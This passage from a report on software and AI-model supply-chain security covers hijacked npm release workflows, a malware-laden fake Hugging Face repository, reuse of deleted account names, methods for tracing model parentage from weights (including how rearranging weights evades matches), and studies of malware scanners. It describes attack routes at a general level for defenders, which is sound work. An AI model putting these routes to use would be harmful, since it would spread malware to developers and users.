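The rule also blocks legitimate releases. It stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages from installing, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. A model hub could similarly warn users when a publisher who normally signs uploads something unsigned, but the warning would not cover publishers who have never signed.

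Attackers can also publish malware with valid provenance if they gain control of a project's workflow. In 2024, two malicious releases of Ultralytics, a Python package for analysing images, came through the project's own workflow, as Santos-Grueiro notes. Larger attacks followed in 2026. On 11 May, Mini Shai-Hulud, a successor to Shai-Hulud, compromised 84 releases of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of web development tools, and then spread to more than 170 packages. According to SLSA, the attacker proposed a code change that caused one of TanStack's workflows to run malicious code. This code altered a shared cache of files, which the release workflow later loaded. The attacker's code then copied the release workflow's identity token from memory and used it to publish the compromised releases.

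GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) said the credentials it described "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". Nine months later, an attacker stole one and used it to publish packages while the workflow was still running. The packages' attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and workflow. A service that met SLSA Level 3 would have blocked this route by isolating the cache and the signing identity. Both workflow runs failed, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

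Better isolation would not have stopped the next attack, because the source code itself was malicious. On 1 June an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious code to several repositories without review. Red Hat's workflows then built at least 32 infected packages with valid provenance, according to the security research group Unit 42. Up to September 2026, Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through a project's own trusted workflow.

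npm now offers staged publishing, which holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. Trusted publishing set-ups created after 3 September 2026 use it by default, according to npm's documentation, and maintainers can approve a release only after a malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). A stolen workflow token is then no longer enough to publish, although a hurried maintainer could still approve a bad release. Hubs could copy this for their most downloaded models, which change much less often than popular packages.

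### False and abandoned names

Attackers on model hubs can often imitate a publisher's identity without stealing it. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a copy of the model's page on Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS. The instructions on the copied page were to run a script, which displayed fake training output while it downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows machines.

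The fake became the top trending repository on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes these numbers as almost certainly inflated. It found that 657 of the accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. The number of victims remains unknown, and the download count is a poor guide to it. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

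A signature from OpenAI would have helped only users who knew to look for one. The attacker could also have signed the fake as Open-OSS with a valid signature. A hub can do more by showing which accounts belong to well-known organisations and by looking for copied model cards.

Derivatives are easier to fake than official releases. HiddenLayer found nearly the same script in six repositories from another account. Most of the repositories had names that suggested quantized or merged versions of popular models. Strangers publish thousands of legitimate models with names like these, so an unfamiliar account would not have looked suspicious.

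An attacker can also take over a name that people already trust. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. Programs usually fetch a model by account and model name, so they may download whatever the new owner uploads. If the original owner moved the model to another account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address, and downloads appear to work as before. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and users receive the attacker's model.

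Saraf and Balassiano registered abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues still listed. They uploaded models with hidden code and gained access to the machines that ran those models on both services. They also found thousands of software projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. Google now checks its catalogue daily for missing owners.

Signing works well against this attack. The new owner of an account name doesn't control the previous owner's signing identity, so a program that checks for the old identity would reject the new files. A simpler precaution is to request one exact version of a repository, which an attacker can't recreate under the same name. Hugging Face could also permanently retire the names of deleted accounts. It already leaves the names of inactive accounts alone, according to a company reply in the forum thread *Claiming inactive username*.

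### Identity and anonymous publishing

Given these attacks, a hub might require every publisher to prove who they are. The best argument for this is that banned users can otherwise return with almost no effort. After the image-model hub Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people, users uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Many of these users would probably have hesitated if Hugging Face had known their legal names.

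But a general requirement would also exclude people with good reasons for anonymity, such as someone who publishes a model of a minority language in a country that suppresses it. Signing through Sigstore can add to the risk because it records the signer's identity in a permanent public log. Identity systems also favour customers of a few large companies. When PyPI introduced attestations, a participant in the forum thread *PyPI now supports digital attestations* pointed out that even the manual method required GitHub's workflow service, which was of little use to projects hosted elsewhere.

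Most users of a derivative need to know that today's file comes from the same person as last month's, but they don't need that person's legal name. A signature from an ordinary key can prove this even if the maker uses a pseudonym. Hubs could therefore let people publish under pseudonyms and require proof of identity only from accounts that claim to represent an organisation. They could also require signatures, under a real name or a pseudonym, for the small share of repositories that receive nearly all downloads.

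This would do little about the re-uploaded models of real people, since their publishers can create a new key as easily as a new account. To address this, a hub could privately check the identity of anyone who uploads high-risk kinds of model and still display a pseudonym. It would then have to protect a list of names that criminals and governments might want.

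## Checking parentage from the weights

Anyone with both models' weights can compare them, without Ana's help, to check her claim that the fine-tuned model came from Northwind's. A signature can't confirm this. Such comparisons can also suggest a parent for the many models whose uploaders never named one.

### Why descent leaves a trace

Training from scratch begins with random weights. If two teams train the same design on the same text from different random starts, their models may behave alike, but their weights will not match position by position. Fine-tuning begins with the parent's weights and usually changes each only slightly.

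Cosine similarity is a standard measure of how closely two models' weights match. If A and B are the two models' weights, listed in the same order, their cosine similarity is A·B / (|A||B|). It is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, an open language model, with the original and got 0.998. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

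Even long retraining often leaves the trace in place, because a network has many equivalent arrangements. Someone could swap two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, and the model would give exactly the same answers. Training rewards better answers, so it does almost nothing to change which arrangement the model has. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, show that in an idealised case training exactly preserves the arrangement set by the random starting weights. The training algorithms developers use only approximate this case, but Zhang and Goldstein still found very strong matches after further training on trillions of words and word fragments.

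Two models trained separately from the same random starting weights will therefore also match, although neither descends from the other. This is rare between companies but quite possible within one.

### What each measure needs

| Measure | What it compares | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct similarity | Weights at the same positions | The weights of both models, in the same shape | Rearranging the weights hides a match |
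| Layer statistics | How widely the weights vary in each layer | The weights of both models | Discards most of the information |
| Singular values | How strongly each weight matrix stretches its inputs | The weights of both models | Less detailed than the full weights |
| Similarity of weight differences | The directions in which models have moved away from a relative | The weights of at least three related models | Useless without a known relative |
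| Outputs | Answers, or the probabilities of each next word | Permission to query both models | Unrelated models can answer alike |

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a list of numbers in different directions when the two are multiplied. They stay the same if someone rotates the matrix or reorders its rows and columns, so they can reveal a match that a direct comparison of the weights would miss.

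Output tests are the only option when a company sells access to a model but keeps the weights private. They can work well. In one trial, a test based on next-word predictions found 146 of 160 true descendants and produced one false match among 2,400 unrelated pairs. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a version that needs less computation, with only 250 runs of each model, and can be used to choose pairs for closer analysis.

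An unusual ability can also be good evidence of parentage. In 2024, investigators asked Llama3-V to read rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones. The test helped show that its makers had copied another model, MiniCPM. Ordinary answers are much weaker evidence, because models of different origin often respond to open-ended questions in nearly the same words.

### How modelDNA scans a model

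Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA, released in July 2026, combines several of these measures in a program that runs on a laptop. It checks a model on Hugging Face as follows:

1. It reads the header of the model file, which lists where each weight matrix is stored.
2. It selects 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive numbers from each matrix it samples, and downloads only those parts of the file. For a model with 7 billion weights this takes about two minutes and 100 to 300 megabytes, compared with 15 gigabytes for the whole model.
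3. It compares the sample with stored samples from 37 base models, using direct similarity, layer statistics, singular values and the small vectors that each layer uses to rescale its inputs.
4. It combines the results into a probability of descent. When it can't compute one of the measures, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, so that a gap in the data doesn't push the result towards a match.
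5. It reports a match at 0.90 or above. Between 0.50 and 0.90 it reports only that the models may belong to the same family.

The positions of the blocks depend on the matrix's role, layer and size, not on its values. Samples from two models of the same shape therefore always come from the same positions and can be compared directly.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the program on 15 models whose makers had documented the parent somewhere other than in the hub's parent field. They scored 13 of these against eight candidate parents, and the right parent ranked first every time. None of the 107 comparisons between unrelated models reached 0.90. The highest score was 0.66, although they describe the range from 0.50 to 0.90 as empty.

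The remaining two models were known hard cases. modelDNA found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and it returned no verdict on a quantized copy in a format it can't unpack. The probabilities come mostly from artificial test pairs, so 0.94 means a strong match but not a 94% chance of descent.

### Recovering the recipe of a merge

A merge is usually a weighted average of its parents. The same average holds at every sampled position, so modelDNA can estimate each parent's share without downloading the whole model.

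Suppose the sampled weights are (1, 2, −1) for model A, (0, 1, 1) for model B and (0.3, 1.3, 0.4) for the merge. If A's share is α, the merge should equal αA + (1 − α)B. Subtracting B from both sides gives merge − B = α(A − B), or (0.3, 0.3, −0.6) = α(1, 1, −2) with these numbers. A's share is therefore 30% and B's is 70%. Real merges never fit this perfectly, so the program minimizes the total squared error, which gives α = (merge − B)·(A − B) / |A − B|². In this example, that is 1.8/6 = 0.3.

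The subtraction matters because the parents of a merge are normally fine-tunes of one base model, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more. With the raw weights, tiny errors would greatly change the estimated shares. The subtraction removes what the parents have in common and leaves only what each fine-tune changed.

The maker of Monarch-7B published its recipe as 36%, 34% and 30% of three models, and modelDNA estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1% from the samples alone. It also recovered the proportions in NeuralPipe-7B, which vary from layer to layer.

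Adding a second parent to the equation always improves the fit a little, even for an ordinary fine-tune, so plausible shares don't prove that a model is a merge. modelDNA therefore confirms a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent. For Monarch-7B, the mixture removed 22%, so the program labelled the result ambiguous even though the shares were right.

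The tester also has to supply the list of possible parents. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch-7B, and when Monarch was on the list, the program correctly assigned Monarch a 100% share. Without Monarch, it assigned 44% to a grandparent. Anyone who read that figure as a merge proportion would get both the parent and the method wrong.

### Telling the parent from the child

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so a high score between two models can't show which came first, and that is often the main question in a dispute. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) approach this question by adding a third model from the same family, which they call a witness.

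In a simplified example, each model has only two weights. The parent is at (0, 0), and two people fine-tune it for different purposes, producing a child at (1, 0) and a witness at (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the other two models are at right angles, so the cosine between them is 0. From the child, the directions to the parent and the witness are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). The cosine between these is about 0.71, because the direction to the witness also leads partly back towards the parent. The model with the lower cosine is therefore the likely parent.

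Real models behave much like this example. Across the language models that Li and colleagues tested, the average cosine was 0.02 when measured from the parent and 0.55 when measured from the child. In general, the rule works if the cosine between the child's and the witness's changes is less than half the ratio of their sizes, |child's change| / (2 × |witness's change|). It can fail when the witness has changed far more than the child or when both have changed in the same way. Three fine-tunes of a small Qwen model, published from different accounts, had changed in almost exactly the same direction, so they could not serve as witnesses for each other.

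The test covered 176 language models in 16 families. With one witness, the method identified the parent in 95.3% of decisions. Averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%, and a variant based on singular directions reached 100%. But Li and colleagues checked the answers against model cards on Hugging Face, so the scores measure agreement with the uploaders' claims, some of which may be false.

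The team also merged pairs of models from the same family. With one witness, the method correctly placed 96% to 97% of the merges below their common base. It can't identify which models went into a merge, so an investigator would still need something like modelDNA for that.

Quantizing models to 8 bits had little effect on the method's accuracy. When Li and colleagues did this to every model in three families, the method still got all 37 parent-child pairs right when it used all the witnesses. They did not test the 4-bit copies that many people download, in which rounding errors can be as large as the changes from a light fine-tune.

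The method must start with at least three models already known to be related. It is also less accurate at telling a parent and child from two siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Disputes can also be about how many generations separate two models. Someone might claim a popular model as a direct child of theirs to take credit for it. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a similarity score for such cases. In families of small image classifiers, the score peaked between 0.83 and 0.88 for parents, at about 0.55 for grandparents and below 0.20 for unrelated models. A checker could therefore set one threshold for any relationship and a higher one for direct parentage.

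### Working without the weights

Two studies from November 2026 tried to recover relationships between models from their outputs alone. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answers on various tasks. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises this probability, and models later fine-tuned from that one keep most of the increase. If a model was fine-tuned on mathematics and then on translation, its parent should match it on mathematics but do worse on translation, and its grandparent should do worse on both.

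The team built 25 family trees of seven or nine models each. Their main method identified the correct parent for 74% of models when it used the training examples as questions, and for 56% when it used similar examples the models had not seen. Naming the base model as the parent every time would have been correct for 32%. A simple comparison of distances between the models' weights found every link in every tree, but did not show which of the two linked models was the parent.

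These results also depend on the favourable assumptions that the tester knows the base model and every fine-tuning task, that there are no merges, and that no member of the family is missing. The last assumption rarely holds on hubs, because people delete models or keep intermediate versions private. The method would have to assign the child of a deleted model to some other parent.

*Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces image models to their base model using only a set of 16 generated pictures. The method identified the right base model in 551 of 576 sets from merges and lightly modified versions, but in only 1 of 360 from models heavily retrained for a style such as anime. Replacing only the decoder, which turns the model's internal numbers into pixels, caused Stable Diffusion 1.5 to be misidentified as Stable Diffusion 2.1 in all 24 sets.

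The distance between picture sets was more useful for checking a specific suspicion. Among 25 documented relatives of known base models, a true family pair scored closer than a false one about 92% of the time. The method also correctly separated SDXL from Playground v2, which reuses SDXL's design but has weights trained from scratch. It could help trace the source of abusive images when nobody has the model, but its error rate is too high for it to serve as proof.

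### Changes that weaken the signal

Heavy retraining gradually moves a model's weights away from its parent's, and adding or removing layers can make a direct comparison impossible. Someone can also deliberately rearrange the weights without changing the model's behaviour. Direct similarity then fails to show the parentage, but singular values and some newer measures still work. Low direct similarity with closely matching singular values is suspicious, because ordinary fine-tuning would not produce that combination.

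*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports a score that such rearrangements left unchanged. The score perfectly separated descendants from independent models on a benchmark of small networks and GPT-2 models. It also correctly classified ten public models as related to Llama 2 (three) or unrelated (seven). However, other researchers have broken fingerprints that earlier work considered robust, so a hub should expect determined evaders to escape detection.

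Distillation means training a new model to imitate another model's outputs. None of the new model's weights come from the original, so these tests can't detect it. Some licences restrict distillation, but a hub can't enforce those terms by comparing weights.

For all these reasons, the absence of a match is weak evidence that a developer trained a model independently.

### False matches across a whole hub

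A false match can lead to a wrongful accusation of theft, whereas a missed derivative leaves a hub's records no worse than they were before. *LiteGuard* (2026) lists the likely harms of false matches as mistaken ownership claims, unnecessary legal procedures and damaged reputations. Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA to miss some derivatives in order to avoid these harms.

Even a very accurate test would produce many false matches on a large hub. Checking 3 million uploads against 1,000 base models takes 3 billion comparisons. With a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, that gives 300,000 false matches. A model trained from scratch would have nearly a 10% chance of being matched to at least one base.

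Most of the published trials are too small to establish a rate even that low. If a method makes no errors in n comparisons, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. So modelDNA's 107 error-free comparisons are compatible with a false-match rate of almost 3%, and supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 error-free comparisons. The output test that made one error in 2,400 would produce 1.25 million false matches if it continued to make errors at that rate.

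A hub can reduce false matches by making fewer comparisons. Checking only the 44,000 repositories that receive nearly all downloads would cut them from 300,000 to 4,400. Many of the remaining pairs have different numbers of layers or different matrix sizes, so the hub could set them aside for other methods. It could also require a match on a second kind of measure, although two measures of the same weights may produce the same errors.

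Zhang and Goldstein offer a more fundamental solution by calculating how likely a match is to arise by chance. Each model represents every word as a list of d numbers. Their program finds the rotation that best maps one model's lists onto the other's, then scores how closely this rotation resembles a simple reordering. The maximum score is d, and the probability that unrelated models would score at least T is roughly d! × e^(−T²/2).

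For a typical d of 4,096, a score of 245 brings the probability of a false match below one in 100 trillion, and an exact copy would score 4,096. A hub could make 3 billion comparisons at that threshold and expect no false matches. But the formula assumes that unrelated models have randomly oriented word lists, so a high score could also come from a shared random start or some other common cause.

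Accusers may also be dishonest. *SELF* (2025) showed that when a fingerprint depends on inputs the tester chooses, the tester can search for inputs that make unrelated models look alike. A hub should therefore choose the inputs itself or use measures that don't need any.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. Four days later Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), writing as HonestAGI, published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, which accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

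The accusation was based on a comparison of the models' weights, layer by layer. For each layer, Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four matrices that control attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to each other. This gave four curves per model, showing how the standard deviations change from layer to layer. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

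Yoon and colleagues also checked some known derivatives. Nvidia's fine-tune of a Llama model had almost the same curves as the original. So did a Qwen model that Alibaba had converted from an ordinary design into a mixture of experts, in which only some parts of the network process each word. The researchers believed Huawei had done the same kind of conversion.

Huawei's research lab denied this the next day. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". It said it had developed and trained Pangu independently on Huawei's own chips.

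TMTPost reported that Huawei's published code contained a copyright notice naming the Qwen team. Huawei acknowledged using other developers' open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice shows that Huawei reused code, which is common and usually permitted, but not that it copied weights, because a company can run another developer's code with weights it trained itself. A former employee also claimed that Pangu had reused parts of Qwen, according to a summary of Chinese press reports in ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025).

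The correlation is suspicious, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Twelve models give only 66 pairs, too few to show how often unrelated models reach 0.9. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues describe as natural variation among models that share training infrastructure and methods. Reducing a matrix with millions of weights to a single number makes coincidences more likely. Two teams' curves might also look alike because the teams used similar designs and training settings.

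HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun the analysis. Both sides could have provided better evidence. The accusers could have compared the weights directly, allowing for rearrangement, and reported the odds of a chance match. Huawei could have given an independent examiner early versions of Pangu from the training run to show whether it began with random weights.

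### How much proof each decision needs

A hub could label a model using one well-tested measure if the label is easy to correct. It should show the result separately from the parent the uploader named, and describe the weights as consistent with descent from a particular model. Bin Adil and Aamir use similar wording and publish the scores typical of unrelated models beside each result. They flag a contradiction only when an uploader has made a specific claim, so they don't treat a blank parent field as a lie.

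Opening an inquiry should require more evidence, because an inquiry takes up the uploader's time and may become public. The hub could reasonably require a match that contradicts the uploader's account and a second kind of measure that confirms the match. During the inquiry, it could ask for training records or early versions of the model. The evidence against Pangu would probably have justified an inquiry, since the correlation and the former employee's claim came from separate sources.

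A match between two models' weights doesn't by itself prove wrongdoing, because most open licences allow people to publish derivatives. It also can't show whether someone has removed the parent's safeguards. Before removing a model for copying, a hub should identify the licence term the model broke and establish which of the two models came first. It should also have an independent examiner repeat the comparison on the full weights, and give the uploader a chance to respond.

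Security warnings call for a lower standard of evidence. If researchers find a hidden fault in a base model, a mistaken warning makes the owner of an unrelated model spend an hour checking, but a missed warning leaves people running a compromised system. A hub could reasonably warn the owner of every model with a moderate match to the base model, privately and without accusing anyone.

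## What studies of malicious packages measured

A file on a model hub can carry malware even when its publisher and the model it came from are known. Package registries have dealt with this problem for longer than model hubs. Researchers have measured how attackers get malware into npm and PyPI, how long it stays there and how often scanners find it.

### The first collections

In *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), Ohm, Plate and colleagues gathered public reports of 469 malicious packages, most of them from npm. The registries had usually deleted the files, so the team searched old mirrors and archives. They recovered 174 packages published between 2015 and 2019 and read the code by hand.

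In 61% of cases the attacker used typosquatting, which means imitating the name of an existing package, such as "jqeury" for "jquery", and waiting for someone to mistype it. In 56% of the packages, the malicious code ran during installation, before the developer had used the package. Packages were available for a median of 67 days before a public report, and a few very long cases raised the average to 209 days. Attackers also reused their work, as all but 17 of the packages either shared malicious code with another one in the collection or were linked to it as a dependency.

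That collection contains only malware that somebody had already noticed. For *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, Duan, Alrawi and colleagues (2020) scanned over a million packages on npm, PyPI and RubyGems (the registry for the Ruby language) to find malware that nobody had noticed. They checked the suspicious packages by hand and reported 339, of which the registries confirmed and removed 278. Adding 312 packages that other people had reported gave them 651 cases. Typosquatting was again the most common route, followed by stolen accounts. A fifth of the packages had been up for more than 400 days and had more than 1,000 downloads.

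The number of victims is hard to estimate from downloads. Duan and colleagues counted 776 million downloads of the four most popular packages, but that includes harmless versions. It was also not always clear what counted as malicious. About three quarters of the packages that stole data took only details such as usernames and IP addresses. npm was still investigating one package, rsa-compat, because the registry had no policy for distinguishing user tracking from data theft.

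In *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) assembled 2,035 malicious PyPI packages, mostly from security companies' lists, and confirmed them with automated checks and manual inspection. The most common behaviours were stealing information and running commands on the victim's machine. Of the 861 packages with download records, 28% went unnoticed for more than two months, and 39% had over 100 downloads before discovery. The most downloaded, "request", whose name is one letter short of the popular "requests", had about 6 million. A mirror run by Tsinghua University still had 1,661 of the packages after their removal from PyPI, because some mirrors copy new packages automatically but do not delete the ones PyPI removes.

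### Faster attacks on bigger targets

Many of the worst recent attacks have come through packages that people already use. Santos-Grueiro searched every npm malware advisory in GitHub's database from April 2023 to September 2026 for attacks on established packages. The search found 1,654 such packages and 4,229 malicious versions, but only 33 separate incidents, because a single worm can infect hundreds of packages. In a closer study of twelve attacks that used stolen credentials, the malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and for 2.5 days in the longest known case.

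Account takeovers made up less than 10% of weekly reports for most of the first quarter of 2026, according to OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks such attacks. Their share jumped in March and again in May.

A malicious package can be downloaded many times even if it is blocked within a few hours. In March 2026 an attacker published malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python package for calling language models. PyPI (2026) received the first report after 1 hour 19 minutes and blocked the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of installations fetched whatever version was newest. That implies more than 100,000 downloads of the malicious releases in about two and a half hours.

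The fall from a median of 67 days to 3.1 hours exaggerates how much registries have improved. The recent figure comes from well-documented attacks, many on popular, closely watched packages, and Duan and colleagues had already found that malware in popular packages tended to disappear sooner. Malware in obscure packages can still last for years. *CHASE* (2026) describes a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service. It had been on PyPI since March 2021 when someone discovered it in November 2024, and it had 37,100 downloads.

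*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead researcher as the 2023 study, provides the largest recent collection that includes the packages' code. It contains 6,420 malicious versions of 4,286 npm packages, nearly all from 2021 to 2025. The team took 7,787 candidates from earlier datasets and advisories, and three experts reviewed each one. The team discarded the 1,367 that fewer than two experts judged malicious, so nearly 18% of the original entries were probably mistakes.

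Most of the attacks were simple. Of these attacks, 72% involved installation scripts, and 21% contained no malicious JavaScript, only a command in the package's settings file. About 80% did not try to evade detection. According to the team, attackers had no need to hide because npm did not scan packages before publication. npm now scans some releases before their maintainers can approve them, which may give attackers more reason to hide.

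Nobody has a reliable count of malicious open-source packages. The security company Sonatype found 454,648 new ones in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. Its competitor ReversingLabs found just over 10,000 in the same year, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). Mass uploads probably explain much of the gap. SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025* mentions one account that uploaded over 150,000 packages in days. ReversingLabs also found that malware on PyPI fell from 1,575 cases to 891, so the growth it measured was mainly on npm.

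### Four ways to look for malware

The simplest scanners apply a list of rules. Some rules use only metadata. Duan and colleagues, for example, flagged packages whose names were very close to a popular one and packages by anyone known to have written malware. Other rules trace what the code does with data, such as reading a private file and then sending something over the network. GuardDog, a scanner from the company Datadog, combines both kinds and takes under three seconds per package. Plenty of ordinary software also reads files and uses the network, so rules that trace data can flag harmless packages.

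A sandbox is an isolated machine where a scanner installs and runs a package while recording which files it opens, which programs it starts and which servers it contacts. This can catch code that the package downloads only after installation. But 41% of the packages in Ohm and colleagues' collection checked for certain conditions before attacking. A malicious version of rest-client, a Ruby package, attacked only when running on a live website, so running it on a test machine would have revealed nothing unusual.

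A machine-learned classifier learns from labelled examples which features separate malware from other packages. It can go out of date quickly. One version of a classifier called SAP caught 87% of the malware from 2021 but only 39% of the malware from 2023. SAP had learned to detect scrambled text, but attackers had switched to shorter, simpler code that resembled ordinary packages.

The newest method has a language model read the code and judge its purpose. Guo and colleagues' 2026 study compared two designs that used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI, which the team rebuilt from a published description, has the model judge the code and then challenge its own verdict. It caught only 44% of the malware, partly because the second step overturned correct verdicts. IntelGuard, which looks up similar known malware for the model to compare with the code, caught 94%. Current models are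 much stronger than GPT-4.1 mini and would probably do better with either design.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a registry receives 10,000 uploads, of which 10 are malicious. A scanner that catches 90% of malware finds 9 of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless uploads, it also raises about 100 false alarms. The staff then get about 109 alerts, of which only 9, or about 8%, are for malicious uploads.

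In general, the share of alerts that are right is pr / (pr + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of uploads that are malicious, r is the share of malware the scanner catches, and f is the share of harmless uploads it flags. When malware is rare, f matters much more than r. In this example, raising r from 90% to 100% would add one correct alert, while cutting f from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 90 false ones.

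The table applies this to five tools from the 2026 test, which used the 6,420 malicious versions and 7,288 popular packages with no known malware. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published results.

| Method | Tool | Malware caught | Harmless packages flagged | Alerts from 10,000 uploads, 10 of them malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | GuardDog | 89.9% | 2.5% | about 250, 9 right |
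| Sandbox | Packj | 95.5% | 63.9% | about 6,400, 10 right |
| Classifier | SAP (decision tree) | 65.6% | 0.07% | about 13, 7 right |
| Language model alone | SocketAI | 44.4% | 0.7% | about 75, 4 right |
| Language model with known cases | IntelGuard | 93.8% | 1.5% | about 160, 9 right |

In the test, 97% of GuardDog's alerts were right because nearly half of the packages were malicious. If one package in a thousand were malicious, less than 4% of GuardDog's alerts would be right.

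Curated collections can make a scanner look better than it is in other ways. They contain only malware that somebody has found, which is presumably easier to find. They also contain many near-copies, so a tool that recognises one package will recognise others like it. In this case the experts used GuardDog to help locate the code they reviewed, and IntelGuard's library of known cases may describe some of the packages in the test. The use of popular packages worked against the tools, because these packages are large and tend to set off more false alarms than typical ones.

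Trials on live uploads give a better idea of how much work a scanner creates. *MalGuard* (2025) reports a scan of all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks. The scanner flagged 144, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test uploads and 6 were pranks. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a 37-day trial on 91,949 PyPI packages, with the scanner set to flag about 0.1% of harmless ones. The scanner found about 2.5 malicious packages a day, roughly one in every thousand scanned, and raised about two false alarms a day.

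A person could easily check that many alerts. But a live trial can't show how much malware the scanner missed, because nobody knows how much was there.

### What PyPI's administrators needed

Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, interviewed two members of the PyPI maintainer community and one academic researcher about why PyPI did not rely on automatic scanning. PyPI had built its own malware checks in 2020, but the administrators turned them off two years later because they raised too many false alarms.

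The administrators considered even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% too high, although it would mean only two false alarms a week on PyPI's 20,000 weekly releases. An administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, and PyPI was already removing about 20 malicious packages a week. Reviewing those packages at a minute each would take all of that time. A scanner that blocks uploads would need to be even more accurate, since each false alarm would stop someone from publishing legitimate work and require an appeal.

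Vu and colleagues then tested PyPI's old checks and two other rule-based scanners on 168 malicious packages and 2,416 presumed harmless ones. False-alarm rates ranged from 15% to 97%. When PyPI's checks covered every Python file, they flagged 94% of popular packages but only 86% of malicious ones. Requiring several alerts before flagging a package reduced false alarms but made the scanners miss much more malware.

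The interviewees also questioned how much scanning could achieve, because many malicious packages had almost no downloads apart from automatic copies by mirrors, and a skilled attacker could always get past a known scanner. They mainly wanted help with the steady flow of crude attacks, so they could spend their time on other security work.

This study is four years old, and the live trials suggest that the best scanners have improved a great deal since. But a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is still ten times the rate the administrators said they would reject.

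### Outsiders report and a few staff decide

In practice, outside security companies and independent researchers do most of the searching. They scan new packages, sort through the false alarms and report what they find to PyPI, which gives the companies publicity for their products. PyPI's administrators then only have to confirm that the code is malicious and remove it.

In 2023 four administrators handled PyPI's malware reports by e-mail. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) counted 1,303 e-mail threads in about five and a half months, including some duplicates and spam. The administrators dealt with most of them within about eight hours, but often took longer on weekends and holidays. PyPI added a "Report project as malware" button in 2024. In 2025 it processed more than 2,000 reports, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days. The team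 has one full-time safety engineer and a handful of volunteers, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook.

Those times are counted from when a report arrives. The LiteLLM attack had already been running for 79 minutes when it was reported, more than half of the total exposure, and a faster response by PyPI's staff could not have shortened that part.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) opened a shared public database for confirmed cases in October 2023. Brown and Harush Kadouri (2023) wrote that it started with over 15,000 reports from OpenSSF's own analysis project, the security company Checkmarx and GitHub. Anyone can submit a case, and someone reviews every submission, according to OpenSSF's *How to contribute*. Each case gets an identifier and a standard machine-readable entry, so a company can use a program to check its installed packages against the database, even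 after the registry has deleted the malicious files.

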